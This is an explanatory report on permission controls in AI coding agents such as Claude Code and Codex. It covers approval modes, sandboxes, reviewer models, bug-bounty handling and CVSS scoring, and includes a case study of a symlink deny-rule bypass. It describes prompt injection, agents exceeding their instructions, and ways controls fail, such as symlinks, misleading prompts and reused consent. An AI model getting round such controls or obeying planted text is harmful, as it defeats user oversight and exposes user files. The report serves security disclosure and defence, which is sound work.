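# Permission bypass flaws in AI agent products: cases, severity ratings and vendor responses

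## How AI agents ask for permission, and what counts as a bypass

An AI agent is a product in which a language model uses tools to run commands, edit files or call online services on the user's behalf. The model makes mistakes, and strangers can mislead it, so vendors add controls meant to keep the user in charge. Some controls require the user's approval before an action goes ahead. Others forbid an action outright or confine the agent to one folder. A permission bypass occurs when such a control fails and the action goes ahead anyway. Security researchers and users reported a number of bypasses in 2025 and 2026, and vendors disagreed with them, and with one another, over which ones were vulnerabilities.

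Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used agents. Both work mainly on software, often on a programmer's own computer, and both vendors document their controls in detail.

### From the model's proposal to the action

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to delete a project's build folder, which is harmless because the compiler can recreate everything in it. The model can't delete the folder itself. It outputs a text request to run a deletion command, and the program around the model determines whether the command runs. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that the program enforces the permission rules, while instructions to the model affect only what the model attempts. Typing "never delete anything" into the chat is therefore a much weaker safeguard than storing a permission rule.

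Rules come early in the permission process. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks a kind of action, an ask rule always prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the action run without asking. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a programmer denies all deletion commands but allows deletion of the build folder, Claude Code still blocks that deletion. Codex rules can also allow, prompt for or forbid a command, and when several match, Codex applies the most restrictive. An allow rule in Codex grants more than one in Claude Code because it lets the command run outside the sandbox, which limits the files and network that commands can reach.

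If no rule matches an action, the permission mode setting determines whether it runs without a prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Codex uses two settings, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox mode sets what commands can reach, and the approval policy sets when the program must stop and ask the user. The ChatGPT desktop app gives combinations of these settings plainer names (ask for approval, approve for me, full access), and OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends "ask for approval" for most tasks.

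Deletion is a good test of these settings because people may not think of it as editing. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* includes deletions inside the working folder among the commands that acceptEdits mode approves. Under OpenAI's *Permissions*, write access to a folder likewise includes deleting what is in it. With no matching rule, and with Claude Code's optional sandbox switched off, the request to delete the build folder fares like this:

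| Product and setting | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | A prompt appears |
| Claude Code, acceptEdits | It runs without a prompt |
| Claude Code, plan | The second model reviews it if auto mode is available; otherwise a prompt appears |
| Claude Code, auto | The second model reviews it |
| Claude Code, dontAsk | The program refuses it |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | It runs without a prompt |
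| Codex, read-only sandbox with prompts on request | A prompt appears |
| Codex, workspace-write sandbox with prompts on request | It runs without a prompt, inside the sandbox |
| Codex, full access | It runs without a prompt or a sandbox |

In Claude Code, no allow rule can approve a command that would delete the user's home folder, the root of the file system or the working folder. Such a command brings up a prompt even in bypassPermissions mode, unless the user has switched that prompt off.

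The approval prompt in Claude Code shows a short description, the command itself and a set of answers. The programmer can approve the command once, refuse it, or in many cases approve it and choose not to be asked again. For a shell command, Claude Code saves that last choice as an allow rule for the whole repository, while a standing approval of file edits expires when the session ends. Claude Code offers standing approvals only when the prompt can show everything they would permit.

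The operating system enforces a sandbox, so the protection does not depend on the program recognising a command as dangerous. If the deletion command mistakenly targets a folder outside the project, the operating system blocks it. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, describes the defaults. Commands can write within the project, except to a few sensitive folders such as the one that holds Codex's own settings. They can read much more widely because compilers need files from elsewhere on the machine, so private files may stay readable. Network access is off. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and any processes they start. Once a user turns it on, those commands run without a prompt by default, even if an ask rule covers the entire shell. An ask rule that specifically names the deletion command still triggers a prompt.

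Projects can include their own settings, which a stranger may have written. Claude Code handles this with workspace trust, a one-time confirmation that a folder is safe to work in. If a downloaded project contains an allow rule for deleting the build folder, the rule takes effect only after the user accepts a dialog that lists it. Deny and ask rules from the same file apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent. The dialog appears only in interactive sessions. Codex may stay read-only until the user trusts the folder, depending on the setup.

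### Approval fatigue and review by a second model

People who see many permission prompts stop reading them, a tendency known as approval fatigue. Early in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, because most prompts concern routine commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they do push back when a question seems worth their attention.

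Many users also set up their agents to skip permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that invokes Python, which permits almost anything. In a survey of 203 users of coding agents, cited in CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

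Anthropic tested the effect. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with a refusal rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home, but that does not easily explain why they refused less often later in a session.

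Both vendors responded by sending routine permission questions to a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, stored rules still apply first, except for allow rules so broad that they would let arbitrary code run. Reads and edits inside the project mostly go ahead, and everything else goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Codex's auto-review considers only requests that would otherwise have stopped for a person, typically because they cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." In the build folder example, Claude Code's classifier reviews the deletion and will probably approve it because the user named the folder, while Codex's reviewer never receives the request because the sandbox already permits the deletion.

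Anthropic withholds the agent's prose and the contents of files and web pages from Claude Code's classifier, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text on a hostile page can influence its decision. The Codex reviewer receives relevant tool outputs, which gives it more context and, presumably, more exposure to text written by an attacker. After a refusal, either agent may look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code returns to manual prompts and Codex interrupts the turn.

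The vendors publish how often their reviewers let a harmful action through:

| Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, synthetic attacks built with Apollo Research | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
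| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic prompt injection in three attack categories | 0.7% |

False alarms are rarer. Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000, and Codex's reviewer turned down about 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. The 17% figure rests on only about nine misses, but it is the one drawn from real behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier usually recognised the danger in these cases but mistook a vague request for approval of a drastic step. Auto mode did much worse in an outside stress test of 128 scenarios, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Using the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, it missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Some of those actions never reached the classifier, but among those that should have reached it, the miss rate was still 70%.

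### What counts as a bypass

A permission bypass occurs when an agent takes an action that, under the product's own settings or documentation, should have been blocked or should have waited for the user's answer. If the user sees no prompt, the bypass is a silent approval. The severity score measures the damage separately. For example, if an agent deletes the build folder despite an active deny rule, that is a bypass even if the compiler restores everything in a minute.

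This definition excludes several things that people commonly call bypasses. One is harm in a mode that the user chose. If someone starts Claude Code in bypassPermissions mode and loses a folder, that is a risk Anthropic warns about and not a bypass, despite the mode's name. Deny rules still apply in that mode, so a deletion that got past one would count. The definition also excludes harm within granted permissions. An agent with write access to a project can delete the wrong subfolder or, in an example OpenAI gives, tamper with a tool installed there that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox. In both cases the sandbox worked as intended, but the permission was broad enough to allow the harm.

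Prompt injection causes the most confusion about what counts as a bypass. In prompt injection, the model reads text in a web page, file or other material and follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. For example, a web page might contain a planted sentence telling the agent to delete the build folder. The model requests the deletion, a permission prompt accurately describes it, and the user clicks yes. The attack has succeeded, but it isn't a bypass because every control worked as documented. Injection and bypass often occur together, when planted text produces the bad request and a faulty control lets it through, but only the faulty control makes it a bypass. Some models are much more susceptible to injection than others. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% with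 auto-review on. They succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against recent Claude models with no added safeguards, and never with auto mode on.

A wrong decision by the reviewing model also doesn't count as a bypass, since both vendors state that review offers no guarantee, but an action that skipped a required review would.

Cases are hardest to classify when the vendor has documented a limit on what a permission rule blocks. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a shell command rule matches the text of the command and "isn't a security boundary around the program." Similarly, a deny rule on a file does not stop a separate script from opening that file, and Anthropic recommends the sandbox to anyone who needs that protection. A user whose file changed despite a deny rule would reasonably feel cheated, but under the definition above this is not a bypass if the limit was in the documentation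 when the action ran.

### How controls fail

Sometimes the program fails to enforce a rule because the agent refers to the same location in a different way. For example, the user has a deny rule for the build folder, but the agent asks to delete the folder under another name and the program finds no match. A common cause is symbolic links, which are file names that point to another file or folder. A program that opens a link usually opens its target, which may be outside the project. A rule can therefore match the link's name but not the target, or the reverse. To prevent this, Claude Code's documentation says that an allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the real path match, while a deny rule applies if either matches.

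In other cases a prompt does appear, but it is misleading or comes too late. For example, a prompt might name the build folder, but when the user approves, the command empties a different folder because "build" is a link to it. Or the program might make the change first and ask afterwards. In both cases, the user did not agree to the actual change before it was made. A log of the session would still show an approval, so the failure is easy to mistake for the user's error.

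An agent can also wrongly apply old consent to something new. A programmer who chose not to be asked again about deleting the build folder has not agreed to delete the folder beside it, and one who trusted a project on Monday has not seen the settings that someone adds to it on Tuesday. The vendors' documentation limits some approvals narrowly. In Claude Code, a rule saved from a permission prompt covers only what the chosen option named. In Codex, a user who overrules the reviewer's refusal approves only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse it.

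## How vendors receive, rate and publish reports

Suppose a programmer finds that Claude Code deletes the build folder despite a deny rule. The programmer could report it on the product's public issue tracker, where anyone can read the details, including people who might misuse them. Or they could use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and waiting to publish until users can protect themselves.

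Large vendors all handle private reports in much the same way. The researcher submits a description of the flaw and proof that it is real. Staff at the vendor, or at a company it hires, then triage the report by checking that the flaw exists, deciding whether it is in scope and judging its severity. The vendor closes the report or accepts it and works on a fix. An accepted flaw may also get a CVE, a public identifier, and a security advisory, in which the vendor states the affected versions and the fix. The researcher often publishes a write-up afterwards. Vendors sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and a researcher may publish a flaw that the vendor declined to fix.

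### Where reports go

HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that host reporting programmes for other firms, and their staff often do the first round of triage.

| Vendor | Main private channel |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A paid programme on HackerOne |
| OpenAI | Paid security and safety programmes on Bugcrowd |
| Google | Google's own Bug Hunters site |
| Microsoft | The Microsoft Security Response Center's own portal; GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has a separate programme on HackerOne |
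| Amazon | In 2025, email to the Amazon Web Services security team, or HackerOne |
| Cursor | In 2025, a private form on its GitHub page, or email |

Vendors take reports through unpaid programmes or through bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports. Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid programme to new reports on 7 May and sent researchers to its bounty programme. Researchers can expect an acknowledgement within three business days under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), and OpenAI (2025) aims for the same. Neither vendor gives a deadline for deciding whether a flaw is real or for fixing it.

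Anthropic expects reporters to provide reproducible steps and a working demonstration, and reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI. It pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. It promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules.

### What is in scope for an agent

Vendors usually separate faults in their software from undesirable output by their models. Anthropic's bounty covers its infrastructure and code, and excludes harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse). Researchers can email reports of those problems to a different address or apply to Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which requires a non-disclosure agreement. If the agent software fails to enforce a deny rule, that is a code fault and belongs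 in the main bounty, even though a model requested the forbidden action.

Anthropic also excludes some consequences of the user's own settings. For example, Claude Code in acceptEdits mode may change a file that other software on the machine later runs, and Anthropic holds whoever turned the mode on responsible. Similarly, under its Copilot bounty rules as of December 2024, Microsoft generally paid nothing for flaws that depended on user configuration. It also generally paid nothing for flaws it could address by changing only the documentation. Anthropic, by contrast, may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk.

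A valid report can also describe a flaw that the vendor is already working to fix. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a broad fix for bypasses of Claude Code's command permission prompt. It still welcomed new reports of such bypasses but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix covered them. Microsoft's Copilot rules similarly excluded categories of flaw that it was already trying to mitigate broadly. This spares a vendor from paying repeatedly for one design problem, but a report marked "duplicate" may overlap with a planned fix rather than an earlier report of the same bypass.

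For agents that run in automated build jobs, the rating may depend on what the job can access. Anthropic treats flaws in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for such jobs, as "non-core" unless the researcher shows that they affect a core asset. It also treats features in beta or research preview as non-core for their first month.

Google opened a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, announcing it in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, it covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without the user's approval. Jules, a coding agent, is in the middle of three product tiers. In a separate programme for misuse of its products, Google distinguishes vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from risks that are part of a useful feature. For such risks, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program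 Rules* recommend protections against large-scale misuse, often without disabling the feature. Many arguments about agents depend on this distinction, because the ability to run commands makes agents both useful and dangerous.

Amazon and Cursor were less explicit about agents in the policies that University of Edinburgh researchers collected in 2025. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Amazon's view that some model problems concern responsible use and have "no clear application security impact." Cursor's policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, but Cursor had patched a flaw in which a prompt injection led its agent to run arbitrary code. The omission therefore didn't necessarily mean that Cursor would reject such a report.

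### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

In its 2024 rules on Bugcrowd, OpenAI excluded model problems from its bounty and directed reports of them to a feedback form, without a reward. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for harmful behaviour that might not meet the definition of a conventional security vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists Codex among the products covered and gives a maximum reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations for fixing them.

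OpenAI accepts reports of third-party prompt injection if an attacker's text can take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for particular kinds.

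The 50% condition helps triage staff, who may struggle to reproduce a single bad result because a language model can respond differently to the same input. But the threshold excludes attacks that would be useful to an attacker who can try more than once. An attack that works 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

A permission bypass in Codex could go to either programme. When prompt injection and a bypass occur together, the model's behaviour is a safety matter and the missing permission prompt is a security flaw. OpenAI's two teams can reroute reports between the programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong one need not start again. Demonstrating the faulty check separately from the model's behaviour helps, because the check may fail every time it receives a certain request, even if the model makes that request only occasionally.

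### Closing statuses

On HackerOne, a new report is marked Triaged once someone has validated it, or Needs More Info if the reporter has to supply something. A report can be closed as Resolved, which normally means the vendor fixed the flaw, or as Duplicate, which normally means the vendor already knew about it. Informative means the vendor read the report but does not consider the issue a vulnerability to be fixed. Not Applicable is for reports that are invalid or out of scope, and the researcher loses reputation points on the site, which does not happen with Informative. Spam has a separate status.

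The status "Informative" is hard to interpret without the vendor's explanation. The vendor may think the product behaved as documented, or it may agree that the behaviour is undesirable but consider the risk acceptable. Piao and colleagues quote GitHub accepting a low risk as a "security/usability tradeoff." The status also doesn't show that the researcher's account was wrong. Google's tracker has more specific labels, such as "Won't fix (Intended behavior)" and "Won't fix (Infeasible)", which at least distinguish a feature from a problem Google can't practically solve.

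### How CVSS builds a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts a set of judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. Scores below 4.0 are rated Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

In version 3.1, the scorer describes how an attack happens by choosing values for four properties:

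- attack vector (AV): whether the attack comes over a network, from a neighbouring network, locally or through physical contact
- attack complexity (AC): whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control
- privileges required (PR): what access the attacker already needs
- user interaction (UI): whether someone other than the attacker has to do something

The scorer then rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none, low or high. Each choice has a fixed numerical weight, and two formulas combine them:

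Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

If there is any impact, the base score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. A final property, scope, changes the calculation when the damage crosses a security boundary, such as when a command escapes its sandbox. A local flaw that needs user interaction but gives the attacker full control scores 7.8 without a change of scope and 8.6 with one.

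Take a deny rule that should stop an agent from reading a private key. Someone plants text in a project, the user opens the project, and the agent reads the key and sends it to the attacker despite the rule. A serious loss of confidentiality has a weight of 0.56, so with no other damage the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. If the scorer chooses a local attack (0.55) with low complexity (0.77), no privileges (0.85) and user interaction (0.62), exploitability is about 1.83. The sum rounds up to 5.5. Other readings of the same incident give other scores:

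| Reading of the attack | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Local, user interaction, limited exposure of data | 3.3 | Low |
| Local, user interaction, serious exposure of data | 5.5 | Medium |
| Over a network, user interaction, serious exposure of data | 6.5 | Medium |
| Over a network, no user interaction, serious exposure of data | 7.5 | High |

Agents make the CVSS ratings for attack vector and user interaction difficult to choose. CVSS treats a malicious document that a victim opens on their own machine as a local attack, which supports a lower score for text planted in a downloaded project. If the agent fetches the text from a web page by itself, rating it as a network attack is easier to justify. Whether the attack requires user interaction is even less clear, because the user started the agent but never agreed to the harmful action. Two competent scorers can therefore rate the same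 flaw differently. The US National Vulnerability Database sometimes publishes its own score beside the vendor's, which can make such disagreements public.

CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, handles some of these cases better than version 3.1. It divides user interaction into passive, such as opening a project in the ordinary course of work, and active, such as deliberately accepting a prompt. Version 3.1 puts both under "required". Under 4.0, a silent approval would often be passive, while a misleading prompt that the user had to accept would usually be active. Version 4.0 also adds a property for conditions that must already exist on the target, and it replaces the scope setting with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems.

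Versions 3.1 and 4.0 also calculate scores differently. For version 4.0, FIRST had experts compare groups of similar flaws. The calculation looks up the score for a flaw's group, then adjusts it within that group. There is no fixed conversion from 3.1. A network flaw that needs no privileges or user interaction and causes serious data exposure, with no other damage, scores 7.5 in version 3.1 and 8.7 in version 4.0. If the same attack also causes full loss of integrity and availability, the score falls from 9.8 to 9.3. Two flaws' CVSS scores can be meaningfully compared only if they use the same version, and preferably come from the same scorer.

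### Other severity scales

Bugcrowd's scale runs from P1, for critical flaws, to P5, for informational findings that usually earn no reward. The company's public taxonomy gives common types of flaw a starting level, which triage staff can change to match the actual harm.

Google rates reports by severity, from S0 to S4, and by priority, from P0 to P4, which indicates how urgently it intends to work on the problem. On both scales, 0 is the most serious. A severe flaw can have a modest priority if few people use the feature. P1 is the highest rating on Bugcrowd but the second highest priority at Google.

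Microsoft rates flaws as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, and has separate guidelines for AI systems. Microsoft gives these ratings for prompt injection:

| What the attacker can do | User interaction | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions for that user | None | Critical |
| The same | One or more clicks | Important |

The harm must affect someone other than the attacker. Microsoft's 2023 *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* says that a manipulated response shown only to the attacker is out of scope. It also counts the ability to insert text into a prompt as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does.

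Microsoft's staff also consider how easy the attack is, so the table alone doesn't determine the rating. The table's main distinction is whether the user has to click, which fits agents imperfectly. If an agent silently sends out a user's files after reading a hostile page, that looks like Critical, but one could argue that opening the page or starting the task was already an interaction. If the user first accepts a misleading approval prompt, Important is the more natural rating, though the damage may be identical. The rating also affected payment, since the Copilot bounty paid only for Critical and Important flaws, from $4,000 to $30,000 in late 2024.

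### Who assigns a CVE

A CVE is an identifier that lets different organisations refer to the same flaw. Its published record may include a severity rating, but the identifier itself does not. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and many software vendors, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, are authorities for their own products. Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became an authority on 28 July 2026, though the article appears to be machine-written. GitHub, another authority, had assigned identifiers to earlier Claude Code flaws.

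The company with the faulty product often decides whether its flaw enters the public CVE catalogue. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the most appropriate authority gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another authority to assign an identifier. MITRE, a US nonprofit, is one of the organisations that can assign one as a last resort. If the flaw isn't public yet and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use a dispute procedure.

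The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as a condition that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy." A deny rule is about as explicit as a policy gets. Several other provisions bear directly on agents:

- Authorities should normally count surprising or poorly documented default settings as vulnerabilities. They may decide otherwise when a default is consistently documented and widely known.
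- They should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults.
- They should not normally count a bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique. A wrong approval by auto mode's classifier would probably fall under this provision and get no CVE.
- They may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI.
- They may assign a new identifier when an incomplete fix leaves part of a flaw in place.

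An authority that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier. But many of these provisions are recommendations and leave a lot to the authority's judgement.

OpenAI's policy is narrower. It generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, which would include the Codex program on a user's computer, but not to problems on its servers. The flaw must be exploitable and important, and OpenAI excludes informational findings and fixes that only add another layer of defence. The policy covers flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so a bypass that its own staff find and fix may leave no public record. CVE counts are therefore a poor way to compare the safety of agent products, because a vendor that assigns CVEs readily will appear to have more flaws than one that fixes its servers without publishing the flaws.

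### Advisories and write-ups

An authority that publicly discloses a CVE must publish the record within 72 hours. A vendor that acts as its own authority must also provide a place where anyone can read vulnerability information without logging in. Vendors usually try to release the fix before or with the advisory, because the description alone may help an attacker find the flaw. Users who update automatically may have the fix before they hear of the problem.

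OpenAI asks researchers to keep details private while it works on a fix, then agrees a publication schedule with them. Under its stricter bounty policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation. It states no exception for closed reports, although it also refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Many researchers set their own deadline, commonly 90 days, so that a vendor cannot postpone publication indefinitely. If the vendor misses the deadline or rejects the report, the researcher's write-up may be the only public account.

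### What 264 vendors publish about reporting

Piao and colleagues sampled 264 vendors from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, had compiled for nine AI categories. They looked for a bug bounty, a disclosure policy or at least a security contact at each vendor, and found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). About 40% paid for reports, and about 16% had a formal programme but did not pay. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI in their policies.

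The researchers then coded which AI problems those vendors accepted. These are some of the results:

| Problem mentioned in a policy | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its responses | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

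The acceptance rate for prompt injection is 71%, but this is based on fourteen mentions. Even so, vendors seem to accept AI flaws more readily when the policy describes the security property that fails than when it describes what the model did. A researcher who finds a permission bypass would probably do better to report that the program ignored a deny rule than that the model obeyed a hostile web page, even if both happened.

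The study sorts vendors into three groups. It calls 46 "proactive" because they give some guidance on AI reports, though only nine of these actively encourage such reports and have detailed rules for them. Another 115 are "silent", meaning they accept security reports but have not adapted their policies to AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", nearly all because they have no reporting channel, while seven explicitly refuse AI reports. Model providers did better than the sample as a whole, with 48% mentioning AI issues or products and 8% lacking any channel.

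Programmes differed less in what they paid. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same price list as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of comparable severity, and four paid less.

All these figures describe written policies, and Piao and colleagues did not submit test reports to see how vendors applied them. Their record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before Google launched its AI reward programme and OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty. Both companies already mentioned AI in their policies, so the new programmes would hardly change the 18% figure, but they changed what researchers can report and be paid for.

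## Claude Code's deny rules and linked files: one flaw scored both low and high

Anthropic published security advisories in October 2025 and February 2026 about two almost identical flaws in Claude Code's deny rules. In both cases, Claude Code could use a symbolic link to reach a file that the user had forbidden it to open. Both advisories give a severity score of 2.3 (Low). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored the 2025 flaw 6.5 (Medium) and the 2026 flaw 7.5 (High).

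### Two advisories in four months

The 2025 flaw is CVE-2025-59829. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025), a copy of the advisory in a public database, explains that Claude Code did not account for links when checking deny rules. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120, which Claude Fast, an unofficial guide, dates to 20 September 2025. The advisory followed on 3 October.

The 2026 flaw is CVE-2026-25724. A researcher at the security company Terra Security had noticed that many AI tools for security testing were wrappers around Claude Code, and wondered what would happen if someone ran one on a malicious project. Terra Security's *The Industry Is Fixated on AI Finding Vulnerabilities* dates the disclosure to 1 January 2026. Anthropic released the fix in version 2.1.7 on 14 January. GitHub reserved the identifier on 5 February and published it the next day, according to the CVE Program's *Claude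 Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026).

Terra Security's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface* acknowledges that the bypass may not look severe on its own. It matters more when a stranger's project contains both the link and text that encourages the agent to open it, because the user can then trigger the bypass just by asking Claude Code to examine the project. By Terra's account, Anthropic quickly recognised the risk.

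### Why the flaw came back

Neither advisory explains why the flaw recurred. The fix for the 2025 flaw may have been incomplete, or a later change to the program may have undone it.

The wording slightly favours an incomplete fix. In 2025 Claude Code "failed to account for symlinks", while in 2026 it "failed to strictly enforce" deny rules when it followed symlinks, which suggests that some check already existed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) also lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected. Taken literally, that includes the versions released just after the 2025 fix, so the flaw was always present. This is weak evidence, because vendors often give such a range without testing each old version.

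Outsiders can't settle the question by reading the code. In *CVE-2025-59829*, Miggo, another security company, reports that it searched for the change behind the 2025 fix but couldn't find it. The public repository had no tags for any 1.x version.

The well-known remedy is for the program to work out a file's real location before it checks the rule, as teaching slides from UT Austin recommend, and to do so on every route by which a file can reach the model. Anthropic's documentation from late October 2026 lists many such routes in Claude Code: the file and search tools, files the user mentions in a prompt, pasted images, material from a connected editor and several kinds of shell command. Anthropic added some of these checks late. For example, deny rules have covered pasted image paths only since version 2.1.290. A fix that covered only some routes would produce this pair of advisories, but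 no public source confirms that this happened.

Related gaps turned up later. According to Anthropic's release notes, a March 2026 release fixed a flaw that let Claude Code, in acceptEdits mode, write new files outside the working folder through a linked folder. Until version 2.1.268, a deny rule that named a folder by its link did not block the same folder under its real name. Some approval prompts also named the link instead of the file it pointed to.

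### The two scores, metric by metric

Anthropic published the advisory in Claude Code's own repository, but GitHub assigned the CVE, so databases list GitHub as the source of the 2.3. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, has the full ratings from both sides:

| Property | Advisory, CVSS 4.0 | NVD, CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
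| Preconditions on the target | Present | No such property |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | Passive | None |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | Low | None |
| Damage to other systems | None | None (scope unchanged) |
| Score | 2.3, Low | 7.5, High |

The scorers agree that the attack comes over a network, is simple and needs no account on the victim's machine. They disagree about what else has to be in place, whether the user takes part, and how much harm follows. The effect of each judgement shows up when the advisory's ratings are changed one at a time and put through the CVSS 4.0 calculation:

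| Change to the advisory's ratings | CVSS 4.0 score |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.3 |
| No preconditions | 5.3 |
| High confidentiality loss, no other damage | 6.0 |
| No user interaction | 6.3 |
| All three changes | 8.7 |

Any one of these changes moves the flaw from Low to Medium. Together they reproduce NVD's assessment in version 4.0 and give a score higher than NVD's 7.5.

Part of the gap between the published scores comes from the different formulas in CVSS 4.0 and 3.1. In version 3.1, the nearest equivalent to the advisory's rating for preconditions is high attack complexity. With that substitution, the advisory's judgements give an exploitability of 1.62 and an impact of 3.37, for a score of 5.0. NVD's judgements give 3.89 and 3.60, for a score of 7.5. The two impact figures are close because version 3.1 scores three small losses almost as high as one serious loss. Version 4.0 puts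 them in different groups, with the three small losses in the lowest one.

| Whose judgements | Score in CVSS 3.1 | Score in CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory's | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| NVD's | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The scores of 2.3 and 7.5 differ by 5.2 points. The gap would be 2.5 points if both scorers had used version 3.1, and 6.4 if both had used version 4.0.

### Which judgements hold up

NVD's rating for user interaction is hard to defend. Someone must start Claude Code and give it work in a folder that contains the link, and "passive" describes that well. NVD itself had rated interaction as required for the 2025 flaw, as CVELogic's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) records. Its two ratings are otherwise identical, so this choice accounts for the whole difference between 6.5 and 7.5. The descriptions of the flaws don't explain the change.

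NVD's High rating for confidentiality is better supported than the Low one. CVSS allows a High rating when an attacker obtains only some restricted information, if its disclosure does direct and serious harm. A stolen private key is a standard example, and people write deny rules for the files they most want to protect. The advisory's own example is less serious. It is a system file that lists the accounts on a computer, and most programs there can read it anyway. A scorer thinking of that file would reasonably choose Low.

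Terra's demonstration ends when Claude Code reads the restricted file. To steal the contents, an attacker would still have to get them out, perhaps by persuading the agent to send them somewhere, and other controls might stop that. This is probably the best argument for the advisory's rating. But the user had forbidden the agent to read the file at all, so reading it was already a loss of confidentiality.

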